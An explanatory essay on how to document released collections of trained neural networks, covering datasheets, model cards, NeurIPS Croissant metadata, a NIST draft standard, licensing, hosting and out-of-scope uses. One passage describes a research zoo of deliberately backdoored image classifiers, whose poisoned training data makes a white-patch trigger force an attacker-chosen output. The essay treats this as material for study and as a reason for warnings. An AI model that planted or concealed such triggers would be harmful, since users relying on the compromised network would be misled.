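# Documenting a released collection of trained models: intended uses, licensing and hosting

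## Model collections and the readers of their documentation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm gives the network examples, such as labelled photographs, and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit the examples. The trained model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, so a single training run can produce dozens of checkpoints.

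A model collection is a set of trained models that researchers release together under one description. A collection generated systematically for study is usually called a model zoo. The documentation has to cover what strangers who download the collection need to know: what the models are for, on what terms they may use them, where the files will be kept and who maintains them.

A little notation helps to show what "systematically" means. Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, a doctoral dissertation on learning from populations of networks, writes the outcome of training as

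W* = arg min_W L(W, D, A, λ)

Here D is the training dataset, A the architecture and λ the hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). L is the loss, a measure of error that training reduces, and W* denotes the trained weights. In practice, training reaches one of many local minima, and which one depends partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (Falk, Schürholt and colleagues, 2025) defines a zoo as a collection of models, each configured by a triple of D, λ and A. The builder of a zoo fixes some of these, deliberately varies the others, and records both.

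### Why researchers release many models at once

One good model is enough for most purposes. Researchers collect thousands for roughly the same reason they collect large samples of anything else. Schürholt argues that the relation between weights and behaviour is too intricate to generalise from a single network, so findings meant to hold for networks in general require a wide variety of them. Weight space learning, the field that has grown up around this idea, treats trained weights as data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes model zoos as the field's empirical foundation.

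In much of the research on model collections, a network is trained to predict some property of other networks, such as their accuracy, from their weights, without running them on test images. Other researchers follow the checkpoints of many runs to see how training unfolds. Researchers also use a shared zoo to compare methods of analysis on the same models. Some want to produce new weights without ordinary training. *WeightCLIP* (2026) describes a method that generates a network suited to a given sample of images. One of the two zoos it uses holds 10,000 checkpoints of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard design for image recognition.

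All of this needs more models than most groups can afford to train, so sharing them is worthwhile. The collections that Han and colleagues list vary widely in size and kind. One has 240 fine-tuned image classifiers. Another, Implicit-Zoo, contains networks that each store a single picture in their weights, including more than 1.4 million made from ImageNet photographs.

### The 2022 Model Zoos collection

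*Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) released a collection that later researchers have often used and criticised. It consists of 27 zoos trained on eight image datasets, with 50,360 models and 3,844,360 checkpoints, which the paper calls model states. Twenty-four of the zoos contain small CNNs, most with only a few thousand weights. Nobody would put such a network into a product, but each takes so little compute to train that the collection could include tens of thousands. The other three zoos contain ResNet-18 networks, a well-known design with roughly 11 million weights.

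The files are on Zenodo, a public repository for research data, in several parts. The record for the part trained on STL10 images, *Model Zoo* (2022), lists three ways of generating the small networks. Some zoos vary only the seed, some vary the hyperparameters with fixed seeds, and some vary both.

Each zoo has its own folder, which contains a readme, configuration files that record the training set-up, and the models with their hyperparameters, performance records and checkpoints. Index files accompany the models that the authors have flattened into vectors. Without an index, a user can't tell which layer each number in a vector belongs to.

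The two headline totals count models and checkpoints. The collection has about 76 checkpoints per model on average, and neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar, so 3.8 million checkpoints provide much less evidence than 3.8 million separately trained networks would. The same applies to CNN Wild Park, a dataset that Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024) describe as 117,241 checkpoints from 2,800 CNNs. Even specialists can confuse models with architectures. Han and colleagues credit the 2022 collection with "over 50K architecture variants", but the 50,000 are trained models, and their own table lists only two small CNN designs and ResNet-18. Documentation can prevent this mistake by stating the number of runs, checkpoints per run and architectures separately.

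### Neither quite a model nor quite a dataset

Machine learning researchers document models and datasets in different ways. A model card is a short document on one trained model that covers its uses, performance and limitations. A datasheet answers a standard set of questions about a dataset, from its purpose to its upkeep. Every item in a model collection is a model, but the people who download the collection use it as a dataset in which each network is one data point. Schürholt and colleagues call their own descriptions "zoo cards", a name modelled on "model cards", though these descriptions serve much of the purpose of a datasheet.

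The difference matters because a model that performs badly can still be useful as data. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, trained 250 vision transformers, a newer design for image recognition, and kept every combination of settings in their plan, including those they expected to perform badly. Someone studying what a poor learning rate does to the weights needs those failures. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, went further and built a zoo of deliberately sabotaged networks. They poisoned part of the training images so that a hidden trigger, in one version a white patch in the corner of the picture, makes the network output a class of the attacker's choosing. Each of these models has a clean twin with the same architecture, hyperparameters and seed, so although the poisoned network is dangerous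 to rely on, a researcher can compare the two to isolate the effect of the poisoning.

Even 50,360 excellent model cards would not explain how the models were sampled. The cards for the ResNet-18 networks in the 2022 collection would differ only in the seed, but a reader would have to open all of them to discover this. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues think this uniformity makes the zoo a poor benchmark, because models with the same hyperparameters behave much alike and a method that predicts accuracy from weights is mostly predicting seed noise. For their own 1,600 ResNet-18 models, they drew the peak learning rate from between 0.001 and 0.1 and the weight decay from between 0.000001 and 0.01, both on a logarithmic scale. Those ranges describe the population, not any individual model. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the broader criticism that existing zoos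 are unstructured or work with a "rudimentary definition of diversity".

Individual model cards also document family relations poorly. The vision transformer zoo of Falk, Meynent and colleagues starts from ten base models, each of which was trained further to produce 24 descendants. A carefully written card will name a model's parent, but it is unlikely to list the 23 siblings. Yet the families are easy to see in the weights, where the average distance between a base model and its descendants is 325, compared with 2,753 between two base models.

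If the releaser does not record which models in a collection descend from which, users may be unable to work it out. Falk, Meynent and colleagues tested an existing method for recovering lineage. When the descendants were successive checkpoints of a single run, the method scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and invented links. The score fell to 0.09 when the descendants differed in their seeds, and to zero when they differed in the training algorithm. Plain accuracy stayed above 98 per cent throughout, but only because most pairs of models are unrelated and "no link" is usually right. Comparing files by eye is no better, since reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the files but not the function they compute.

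A researcher who develops a method on some of the models has to test it on others, and a careless split into training and test sets makes the test unreliable. If checkpoints are assigned at random, the method may be trained on epoch 40 of a run and tested on epoch 50 of the same run, so it has in effect already seen the test model. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Schürholt and colleagues therefore divide their collection by training run. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues do the same, assigning 1,120 of their ResNet-18 runs to training, 240 to validation and 240 to testing. They also keep every sabotaged network in the same set as its clean counterpart.

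Even splitting a collection by run does not ensure that the training and test models are unrelated. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built a vision transformer zoo of 728 models from five base models, so its training and test models almost certainly share base models. A good score there shows that a method can handle new fine-tunings of familiar base models, but it is little evidence that the method would work with an unfamiliar one. For another zoo, with varying architectures, they set aside 96 models with unseen architectures and another 72 that are larger than any in training, which allows a harder test. Users can distinguish these cases only if the documentation states what the training and test sets have in common.

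Curated zoos do not seem necessary for training a general-purpose system on weights. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues trained one on 2,000 models downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for trained models. For 31.4 per cent of the collection the name gave no hint of the architecture, and for about half there was no information on the training data. Falk and colleagues found that their system still often did better than systems trained on laboratory zoos, and they concluded that curated zoos are "not indispensable". But a collection like this does not help someone who wants to know why two models differ, because nobody can attribute the difference to a dataset or learning rate that nobody recorded.

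### Who reads the documentation

The most frequent reader is probably the reuser, a researcher who wants to know whether the models suit a particular research question. Often they don't, and learning this early saves time. Falk, Meynent and colleagues state that they optimised their zoo for diversity and that it is not directly aimed at finding the best-performing vision models, so someone looking for a strong classifier can stop reading there. Reusers of a zoo with sabotaged networks need a blunter warning, because a file copied out of its folder looks like any other.

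A journal or conference reviewer asks whether the collection matches its description and supports the authors' claims. The seed-only ResNet-18 zoo shows that a collection can match its description and still be a weak basis for a benchmark. Some of the announced models may also be unavailable. Falk, Meynent and colleagues announced 250 published models, but Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, who wanted to use them, report that only a small subset had been released. These were too few to train and evaluate their methods, so they built a new zoo.

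A lawyer needs to know on what terms others may use the models, and whether the releaser was entitled to grant those terms. A licence states what the rights holder allows others to do with the material and under which conditions. For a zoo of small networks trained from scratch, the lawyer must consider the training images and the releaser's own work. The assessment is harder when a collection builds on models from elsewhere. Three of the five base models behind Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' vision transformer zoo are public checkpoints by other people, and the other two come from the earlier zoo. The content of a collection can also raise questions. Han and colleagues list a collection of 60,000 small add-ons to an image generator, each fitted to a single picture from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

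A regulator, or a company's own compliance office, wants to know where a model came from, which models were derived from it, and who is responsible for it. Falk, Meynent and colleagues connect lineage to intellectual property, liability and certification, and Schürholt hopes that the study of weights will one day provide measures of provenance and similarity for these purposes. Lineage recovery did badly in the experiment above, so a regulator still depends on written records.

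The last reader is the archivist, who has to identify the collection and keep it usable after its authors have moved on. The host is the service that stores the files and lets people download them. A maintenance plan is a statement of who will keep, correct, update and if necessary withdraw the collection, and how users will be told. The Zenodo record for the STL10 part gives an archivist useful details. It lists the material as a dataset, version 1.0, 32.6 gigabytes, and provides a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for every file. Its description is less reliable. It gives "cifar_" as the beginning of the file names, though the networks were trained on STL10, and it puts the whole collection at 24 zoos and 47,360 models, which is three zoos and 3,000 models fewer than in the paper. The missing models are presumably the ResNet-18 networks, and an archivist who copies the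 record's totals will leave them out of the catalogue.

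## What the documentation standards ask for

The main documentation standards were written either for datasets of things like text and photographs or for single models intended for use, so anyone who releases a collection of models has to adapt the standards' questions. The datasheet is the easiest to adapt because it describes a set of items and how the set was assembled.

### The datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The first draft appeared in March 2018 and the final version in 2021. The final version has 50 questions in seven groups, each ending with an invitation to add other comments. The motivation questions are about why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it.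 The composition questions cover its contents, and the collection process questions cover how its creators obtained them. A short group covers preprocessing, cleaning and labelling. The remaining 18 questions, on uses, distribution and maintenance, cover what happens once other people have the files.

Gebru and colleagues tested early versions of the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. They found that the teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions placed with the relevant stage of the work, so they moved these questions out of a separate group and into those stages. After feedback from lawyers, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts, so that creators would not have to make legal judgements. Someone releasing models can likewise state which images were used in training and on what terms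 they were obtained, and leave the legal conclusion to someone qualified to draw it.

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions on composition and collection before collecting data, and to answer them afterwards. They want creators to answer the questions on distribution and maintenance before release. Reading the questions early is worthwhile for models too, because if the training script does not log the seed, or overwrites the early checkpoints, creators cannot recover them at release.

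In a template for creators to fill in, Gebru and colleagues warn that the questions "are not intended to serve as a checklist", and they advise creators to add, revise or remove questions as needed. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, since a bare "yes" to a question about the licence would not help readers. They included the same warning about checklists in a January 2020 draft but not in the final text, where they still say that the questions are not prescriptive.

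"Datasheets for Datasets" says that writing a datasheet should not be automated, because its main purpose is to make creators think. This is harder to accept for a model collection, since typing out the learning rates of tens of thousands of networks by hand would be impractical and lead to mistakes. It seems more sensible to let the training code record the facts about each model and have a person write whatever holds for the whole collection, including its flaws.

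Gebru and colleagues said in the January 2020 draft that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions, or as proof of what a dataset contains. A releaser needs configuration files, version numbers and checksums for those purposes.

### When an instance is a model

An "instance" in a datasheet is one item of the dataset, such as a photograph. In a model collection, it is a model or a checkpoint, and the releaser has to say which. Gebru and colleagues ask for the number of instances of each type, so separate counts of models and checkpoints belong there. The datasheet does not mention architectures, so the releaser has to add a count of them.

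Several other composition questions also fit models well. The question about relationships between instances covers lineage. The releaser can explain a split by training run under the question about recommended data splits. Neighbouring checkpoints count as redundancies, and crashed runs count as missing information. If the models are a sample, as they nearly always are, the releaser should give the ranges from which the hyperparameters were drawn.

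Gebru and colleagues also ask whether a dataset depends on outside resources and whether anyone guarantees that those resources will continue to exist. The question also matters for fine-tuned models, because some are released as small add-ons rather than as complete files, and a collection of add-ons becomes useless if the base model disappears.

Many of the questions, such as those about paying crowdworkers to label data, seem not to apply to a set of weights. But the questions about notice and consent may still apply to the training data. Gebru and colleagues recommend a broad view of when a dataset relates to people, which includes any dataset with text that people wrote. On that view, anyone who releases add-ons fitted to photographs of celebrities should probably answer the notice and consent questions. For well-known training data, a link to that dataset's own documentation may be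 enough.

The preprocessing questions from Gebru and colleagues apply to a collection of models with only a change of vocabulary. Typical steps are flattening the weights into vectors, storing them at lower precision and dropping runs that failed to train. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the creators kept the raw data, which here means the original checkpoints.

### Uses, distribution and maintenance, question by question

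The first question in the uses group is whether anyone has already used the dataset. For a new collection, the answer will usually be the releaser's own experiments, such as predicting a network's accuracy from its weights. Gebru and colleagues then ask for a repository that links to papers or systems that use the dataset. Such a repository can direct people to faults that later users find. Someone who downloads the 2022 collection today, for example, would benefit from a link to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' criticism of its seed-only ResNet-18 zoo. The next question is what other tasks the dataset could serve, and releasers tend to answer it by listing uses they hope for. They can keep the answer useful by separating the tasks somebody has tried from those that only seem plausible.

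Gebru and colleagues also ask whether anything about the dataset's composition or how it was made might affect future uses, and what users could do about it. For a model collection, this is probably the most valuable of the 18 questions. The answer is the place to report narrow hyperparameter ranges, base models that appear in both the training and test sets, failed runs kept on purpose, and networks with hidden triggers. The last question in the group is which tasks the dataset should not be used for. With a model collection, people can misuse a single network, for instance by putting a tiny classifier into a product, or the whole collection, for instance by treating networks that differ only in their seed as a sample of networks in general.

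The distribution questions are mostly factual:

- **Will third parties receive the dataset?** For a public release this is obvious, but the releaser should say whether they will receive all of it.
- **How will they receive it, and does it have a DOI?** A DOI is a permanent reference that still works when the web address changes. If a collection is spread over several records, users need to know which DOI identifies the part they used.
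- **When?** A staged release needs a date for each stage.
- **Under which licence or terms of use?** The answer should cover the weights, the code and the tables of results, which may have different licences.
- **Have third parties imposed restrictions?** For models, the third parties are mainly the owners of the training data and of any base models.
- **Do export controls or other regulations apply?** For small image classifiers the answer is probably no. For large or deliberately dangerous models the releaser should check.

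The maintenance questions start with who will support, host and maintain the dataset. These are often different parties, since a repository may keep the files for decades without correcting them. Gebru and colleagues also ask for a way to contact the owner or curator. If a doctoral student built the collection, a university address may not work for long. They also ask for an erratum, a list of known errors, which would be useful on the Zenodo record for the STL10 part of the 2022 collection.

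The question about updates covers how often they will happen, who will make them and how users will hear of them. Adding models to a zoo changes the sample, so a score on version 1 may not be comparable with one on version 2. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether older versions will remain available, and for this reason the answer should be a firm yes where possible. Another of their questions is about limits on how long anyone may keep data about people. Most zoos can skip this, but a releaser who trained on images with a deletion date has to say what will happen to the networks on that date.

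The last question is whether others can contribute, and whether anybody will check what they send. Checking a model takes more work than glancing at a photograph, because someone has to load the model, run it on the test images and compare its accuracy with the stated figure.

Even after this translation, users still need the architecture in a form they can load, the software versions, the seeds and hyperparameters, and the performance of each model. They would also benefit from knowing how much computing power, money and energy the collection took, a question that Gebru and colleagues included in the January 2020 draft and later removed. The answer may be a side issue for photographs, but readers can use it to judge whether rebuilding a collection of models is realistic if the files vanish.

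### Model cards and other formats

Google researchers published the model card in 2019 as a follow-up to the datasheet draft, and Hugging Face provides a template for one. A card covers a model's intended use, performance and limitations. The intended use is usually the same for every model in a collection, so the releaser should write it once. Performance differs between models and fits best in a table with one row per model. Most limitations apply to the whole collection, but a model with a hidden trigger needs its own warning, which should be distributed with the file. Individual cards make sense mainly for such models and for those that someone might want to use alone.

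Other formats exist for documenting datasets, but none seems to offer a releaser of models much that a datasheet lacks. Data statements are a similar set of questions for language datasets, and Gebru and colleagues suggest merging them into a datasheet where they fit. A data card is a lighter datasheet, like the one Google released with its Open Images photographs. The Data Nutrition Project's Dataset Nutrition Label includes some of the datasheet's questions.

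### How NeurIPS turned the norms into rules

Datasheets are voluntary, but researchers must follow the rules of the conferences where they publish. For its new Datasets and Benchmarks track, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2021), a major machine learning conference, required authors to submit a separate document with each new dataset. The document had four parts: documentation and intended uses; an address where reviewers could see the data; a statement that the authors "bear all responsibility in case of violation of rights"; and a plan for hosting, licensing and maintenance. For the first part, NeurIPS recommended frameworks such as datasheets, nutrition labels and data statements.

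The responsibility statement is a bigger commitment for a model collection than it looks, because authors who fine-tune other people's base models take responsibility for rights in material they did not make and may know little about.

NeurIPS let authors choose any host, provided they ensured access and necessary maintenance. Authors had to explain how the data would remain available for a long time, and NeurIPS strongly recommended a persistent identifier such as a DOI. Reviewers considered whether the plan was convincing. In select cases, authors could delay the release until a year after the submission deadline.

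By 2025 the emphasis had moved to files that a machine can check. Croissant is a format for describing datasets in JSON, which stores structured data as plain text. NeurIPS (2025) expected a Croissant file for every dataset, even when the format did not support the dataset's file types. If the Croissant file was invalid or the data inaccessible, NeurIPS could reject the paper without review.

The track is now called Evaluations and Datasets. Its chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the Croissant file must also contain Responsible AI (RAI) fields. They argued that standard information on how a dataset was made, its limits and its intended use reduces misuse and misleading conclusions. NeurIPS (2026) requires eight fields in its hosting guidelines and warns that omitting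 them may be grounds for rejection. The right-hand column below adapts these fields to models.

| RAI field | What authors must state | For a model collection |
|---|---|---|
| Data limitations | Gaps, quality problems and limits on where the data apply, with uses the authors advise against | Architectures and settings outside the collection; a warning against deploying the networks |
| Data biases | Known or suspected skews and their likely effect | Too many models of one design, or only successful runs; skews in the training images |
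| Personal or sensitive information | Any information on matters such as age, gender, health or beliefs | Whether the training data concern people, and whether the weights might reveal anything about them |
| Data use cases | What the data represent, the evidence for this, and the uses with and without such evidence | Analyses the releaser has tested, and likely ones that remain untested |
| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, including misuse, and any mitigations | The research it makes possible; the danger from sabotaged or harmful models |
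| Synthetic data | Yes or no | Open to interpretation |
| Source datasets | The address of every dataset from which this one derives | The training data and, sensibly, the base models |
| Provenance activities | How people and software collected, processed and annotated the data | Training code, choice of hyperparameters, selection of checkpoints |

The synthetic data field is awkward for a model zoo. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* tells authors to answer yes if the dataset includes any synthetically generated content. Taken literally, that covers every zoo, because an algorithm produces all trained weights, but most readers will take the term to mean artificial images or text. It is probably clearest to answer for the training data and describe the training itself under provenance activities.

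The same guidance is more helpful on sources. NeurIPS asks anyone submitting a generated dataset to name the original data "even if the final dataset bears little surface resemblance to the original". By the same reasoning, a releaser of networks trained on photographs should list the training images, even though the weights look nothing like them. NeurIPS also warns that restrictions on the original data carry over to data derived from it, such as a licence that forbids commercial use.

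The metadata that NeurIPS requires in 2026 does not include a maintenance plan, which authors had to supply in 2021. An earlier wording of the NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines listed a release maintenance plan among 20 RAI fields for authors to fill in where relevant, but the plan is not one of the eight compulsory fields. A Croissant file can therefore pass without naming anyone who will correct the models. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers still says that new datasets should remain available long-term, but availability is only part of maintenance, so careful releasers will include the plan anyway.

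NeurIPS has become stricter about access. The data for an accepted paper must be public by the deadline for the paper's final version, or the paper may be removed from the proceedings. Gated access, where users must first identify themselves or accept terms, has been an exception since 2021. NeurIPS allows it only where the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data, and where the procedure is quick, open to a large section of the public and certain to last for many years. A zoo of sabotaged networks might qualify, but wanting to know who is downloading the models would not be a sufficient reason.

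### Weight files and the Croissant format

Besides the RAI fields, every dataset needs the core of a Croissant file, which contains the dataset's name, address and licence and describes its files. A "FileObject" entry describes one file, such as a zip archive. A "FileSet" describes a group of files that match a pattern. A "RecordSet" lists the fields in the files' data and their types, so that software can load the records automatically.

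Several large hosts generate the core part of a Croissant file for their users, but Hugging Face does this only for certain file formats. A folder of checkpoints has no ordinary rows and columns, so its owner may not get a Croissant file automatically.

NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to submit a Croissant file even if Croissant can't handle their file types. The file should describe the dataset as a whole and its files, with FileObject and FileSet entries, but may omit RecordSets. NeurIPS gave the same advice in 2025. Neither version mentions weights, but both seem clearly to apply to them. Authors should still try their file in the online validator before the deadline, because the hosting guidelines list a RecordSet as a required field and mention no exception. They can write the file by hand or with a Python package. Croissant Baker, a tool in early development, can also scan a folder and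 draft the file.

A releaser can go beyond the minimum by adding a table with one row per model, giving its seed, hyperparameters, accuracy, parent model and file path. Croissant can describe this table with a RecordSet. The weights remain opaque, but a user can then find all the networks trained with a high learning rate, for example, without downloading the whole collection.

It is less clear how many Croissant files a collection needs. NeurIPS asks for one per dataset and a web page describing the whole, but does not discuss whether a zoo counts as a dataset. For a release like the 2022 collection, one file per zoo would be reasonable, since zoos trained on different images have different sources and possibly different restrictions, although the files would repeat a lot of information.

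In 2026 NeurIPS also requires any dataset over 4 gigabytes to include a small sample and an explanation of how the authors chose it. A year earlier it only suggested a sample, for datasets above a terabyte. The STL10 part of the 2022 collection is well over 4 gigabytes, so it would now need one. A reviewer would learn more from a few complete training runs than from the same number of checkpoints picked at random.

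### Formal standards in preparation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a standard for documenting datasets and models. In its *Extended Outline* of the proposed standard (2025), NIST asked reviewers whether it would be feasible to combine the dataset and model templates, which would have suited model collections well. The July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), still has two separate templates.

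A model collection fits the dataset template better under the draft's definitions. Amironesei and Dunietz define a dataset as a collection of data with a shared format, and an AI dataset as one intended for training or evaluating an AI model or system. A zoo for training networks that take weights as input meets both definitions. They define an AI model as a model used in an AI system, but many networks in a zoo will never be part of such a system.

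The basic dataset template requires only the information that identifies the dataset. Intended use, usage rights and maintenance are all optional. The draft also contains a stricter "default profile", which divides these fields into smaller ones. This profile requires a licence if outsiders can get the dataset under specific terms, and a version number and release date if they can get it at all. Stating out-of-scope uses remains optional.

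The default profile also requires providers to describe how they assessed a dataset's suitability for each intended use they define. A releaser who lists ten intended uses for a model zoo must therefore describe ten assessments, which is a good reason to list fewer uses.

The default profile for models includes a lineage field but makes it optional. This is a weakness for collections, where missing lineage can spoil a test set. However, the draft lets any interested party write a profile that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory, so researchers who study weights could write one for model zoos. When citing the current draft, it is safer to refer to fields by name than by number, because some cross-references in the model profile give the wrong numbers.

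NIST accepted comments for the next revision until 16 September 2026. On its project page, last updated on 30 July, NIST describes that revision as "possibly final". It will then go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Both bodies would have to take up the proposal, and its text may change in the process. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, and words like "shall" would bind only those who claim to conform to it. For now, a releaser can use the draft as a source of good questions but can't claim to meet an international standard by following it. NISO (2026), a US standards body for libraries and publishing, has announced plans to develop a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems.

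The table below matches the elements of a documentation section to these standards. The NIST column follows the default profile for datasets, except for lineage, which comes from the profile for models.

| Element | Datasheet (Gebru and colleagues) | NeurIPS 2021 | NeurIPS 2026 | NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Question | Required | Required | Recommended if the tasks are defined |
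| Out-of-scope uses | Question | Not named | Required, under data limitations | Optional |
| Evidence of fitness for use | No direct question | Not named | Required, under data use cases | Required if there is an intended use |
| Licence | Question | Required | Required | Required if outsiders have access under specific terms |
| Sources and other people's rights | Question | Statement of responsibility | Source datasets required | Rights holders recommended, if any |
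| Lineage of the models | Question on relationships between instances | Not named | No separate field | Optional |
| Host or download address | Question | Required | Required | Recommended if online |
| DOI | Question | Strongly recommended | Not required | No separate field |
| Contact and maintainer | Questions | Maintenance plan required | No required field | Contact recommended if outsiders have access; maintainer optional |
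| Updates and versions | Questions | Maintenance plan required | No required field | Version and date required if outsiders have access; policy recommended if updates are likely |
| Corrections | Question on errata | Not named | No required field | Change log optional |
| Withdrawal | Question on how users will learn of obsolescence | Not named | No required field | Date required if planned; policy recommended if support is ongoing |

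## Stating intended and out-of-scope uses

The standards call for a statement of what a collection is for and what people should not do with it, but the releaser still has to decide how to word it. It is easiest to start with the intended uses, because writing down the evidence for each one shows where that evidence stops. Most of the warnings about out-of-scope uses come from those limits.

An intended use is a purpose that the releaser made the collection for and has evidence that it suits. A whole field of research is too broad to count as an intended use. In an appendix to *Model Zoos*, Schürholt and colleagues list four intended uses for the 2022 collection: developing or evaluating methods of analysing models, understanding how training unfolds, learning compact representations of weights, and generating new models. They list no out-of-scope uses. A researcher can't tell from these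 four phrases whether the collection suits a particular experiment.

A more helpful entry names a task, such as predicting a network's accuracy from its weights. The evidence for this one is already in the paper. Schürholt and colleagues fitted linear models, about the simplest predictors there are, to each of the 27 zoos. As input they used either the raw weights, meaning every number in the network in a fixed order, or a few statistics per layer that describe how its weights are distributed. With the layer statistics, the predictions of accuracy had an R² of between 69 and 99 per cent. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. A score of 100 per cent is perfect, zero is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.)

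The entry should next give the conditions under which the evidence holds. NeurIPS asks for these, along with the measure of success, for every task that authors say they have validated. The 2022 results on predicting a checkpoint's epoch show how much the conditions can matter. Layer statistics predict the epoch with an R² of 97.8 per cent in the MNIST zoo where only the seed varies, but about 14 per cent in the two MNIST zoos where the hyperparameters vary as well. Quoting only the higher figure would be accurate but would mislead most readers. The entry should say that the method predicts training progress well among networks with identical hyperparameters and poorly when the hyperparameters differ.

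The evidence can come from other researchers' experiments rather than the releaser's own. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt and colleagues report no experiments on generating networks, but they cite earlier work that did this with similar small networks. That is reasonable support, provided the entry states which zoos the earlier researchers used.

### "Not tested", "known to fail" and "should not be done"

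Developers who release models use the phrase "out of scope" for very different things. In the card for Meta's language model *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, it covers uses that break the law, uses that Meta's licence or acceptable-use policy prohibits, and uses in languages that the card does not list as supported. Trying the model in an unsupported language is much less serious than breaking trade law. Meta adds a note about languages after the list, which suggests that the list alone was not clear enough.

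It helps to attach one of three labels to each out-of-scope use.

"Not tested" means that the releaser has no evidence either way. For example, Schürholt and colleagues suggest that researchers might diagnose from a model's weights whether it has learned a particular bias. None of their benchmarks tests this, so an accurate entry would be "We have not tested whether these zoos are suitable for detecting learned bias." Readers are free to test it themselves. NeurIPS wants authors to list untested uses even when they look like natural extensions of the dataset's purpose. Those are probably the ones most worth listing, because readers are more likely to think of them.

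A use should be labelled "known to fail" only if there is a result showing the failure, or at least a reason why failure is certain. For example, the smallest networks in the seed-only zoo trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, classify only about 49 per cent of the test images correctly. The documentation should show that figure to anyone hoping to sort photographs with them.

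Saying that a use "should not be done" is a judgement about harm, and it can apply even to a use that would work. For example, a network with a hidden trigger may classify ordinary pictures well, which is why someone might put it into a product. For each such use, the releaser should state who could be hurt and how. The releaser of a collection of tiny digit classifiers may have no harmful uses to list, and shouldn't invent any.

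Mixing up the labels misleads researchers. If the releaser forbids a use merely because nobody has tried it, cautious researchers will stay away from a good experiment. Somebody will also spend weeks rediscovering a known failure if the releaser describes it as untested.

### Why fixed seeds make a method look better than it is

One result from the 2022 collection needs an out-of-scope entry more than any other, because its numbers look excellent. It concerns the initialisation method, the rule for drawing a network's starting weights. Schürholt and colleagues used four such methods in the zoos with varying hyperparameters, and tested whether a linear model could identify which method a network had started with from its trained weights. Guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

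Two of the MNIST zoos use the same grid of 256 combinations of settings, with ten networks for each combination. In one zoo, every network has its own random seed, while in the other, the ten networks for each combination have seeds 1 to 10. The linear model identified the initialisation method from the raw weights for 42.6 per cent of the networks with random seeds and 94.3 per cent of those with fixed seeds.

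The fixed seeds make the task much easier because the seed and the initialisation method together determine the starting weights. Ten seeds and four methods give only 40 starting points for 2,560 networks, so 64 networks share each one. Schürholt and colleagues put 70 per cent of the runs in the training set, which would include about 45 of those 64 on average. Training changes the weights, but apparently not enough to hide where they started. The linear model can in effect learn which method goes with each of the 40 starting points, then recognise those starting points in the test networks.

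Schürholt and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the weights for some of the CIFAR-10 zoos, and the maps fit the explanation. The networks form clear clusters by initialisation method when the seeds are fixed, but the map has little structure when the seeds are random.

Networks in the random-seed zoo don't share starting weights that the linear model could learn to recognise, so it has to identify the initialisation method from patterns that hold for any seed. The methods probably differ mainly in how widely they spread the starting weights, and a sum of individual weights is a poor measure of spread. Using layer statistics, which measure spread directly, the linear model was right for 77.6 per cent of the random-seed networks and 79.8 per cent of the fixed-seed ones, so the choice of seeds made almost no difference. Trained networks therefore contain information about how they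 were initialised, but a linear model on raw weights finds little of it that applies to a new seed.

The same pattern appears beyond MNIST. Across the eight pairs of zoos that allow this comparison, predictions from raw weights scored between 34 and 49 per cent with random seeds and between 67 and 98 per cent with fixed ones. The choice of seeds also affects predictions of other properties, such as accuracy. On MNIST, predicting accuracy from raw weights gives an R² of 66.5 per cent in the fixed-seed zoo and minus 11.2 per cent in the random-seed zoo. Someone who worked only with fixed seeds could therefore publish a respectable result for a method that does worse than guessing the average on networks with new seeds.

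None of this makes the fixed-seed zoos defective. Schürholt and colleagues built them so that researchers could hold the seed constant and isolate the effect of the hyperparameters, and the zoos are well suited to that. The out-of-scope entry therefore has to name the claim that they cannot support:

> The fixed-seed zoos are unsuitable for showing that a method can read a network's properties from its raw weights when the seed is new, because networks in their training and test sets share starting weights. On MNIST, a linear model identified the initialisation method for 94.3 per cent of networks with fixed seeds but only 42.6 per cent with random seeds. The random-seed zoos are suitable for this purpose.

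The opening sentence would be enough as a warning. Adding the reason lets readers recognise related mistakes that the releaser didn't think of, and the last sentence gives them an alternative. A releaser could also suggest training on seeds 1 to 8 and testing on 9 and 10, so that the test networks have starting points that don't appear in the training set. This ought to help, but *Model Zoos* reports no such experiment, so the releaser would need to label the suggestion "not tested".

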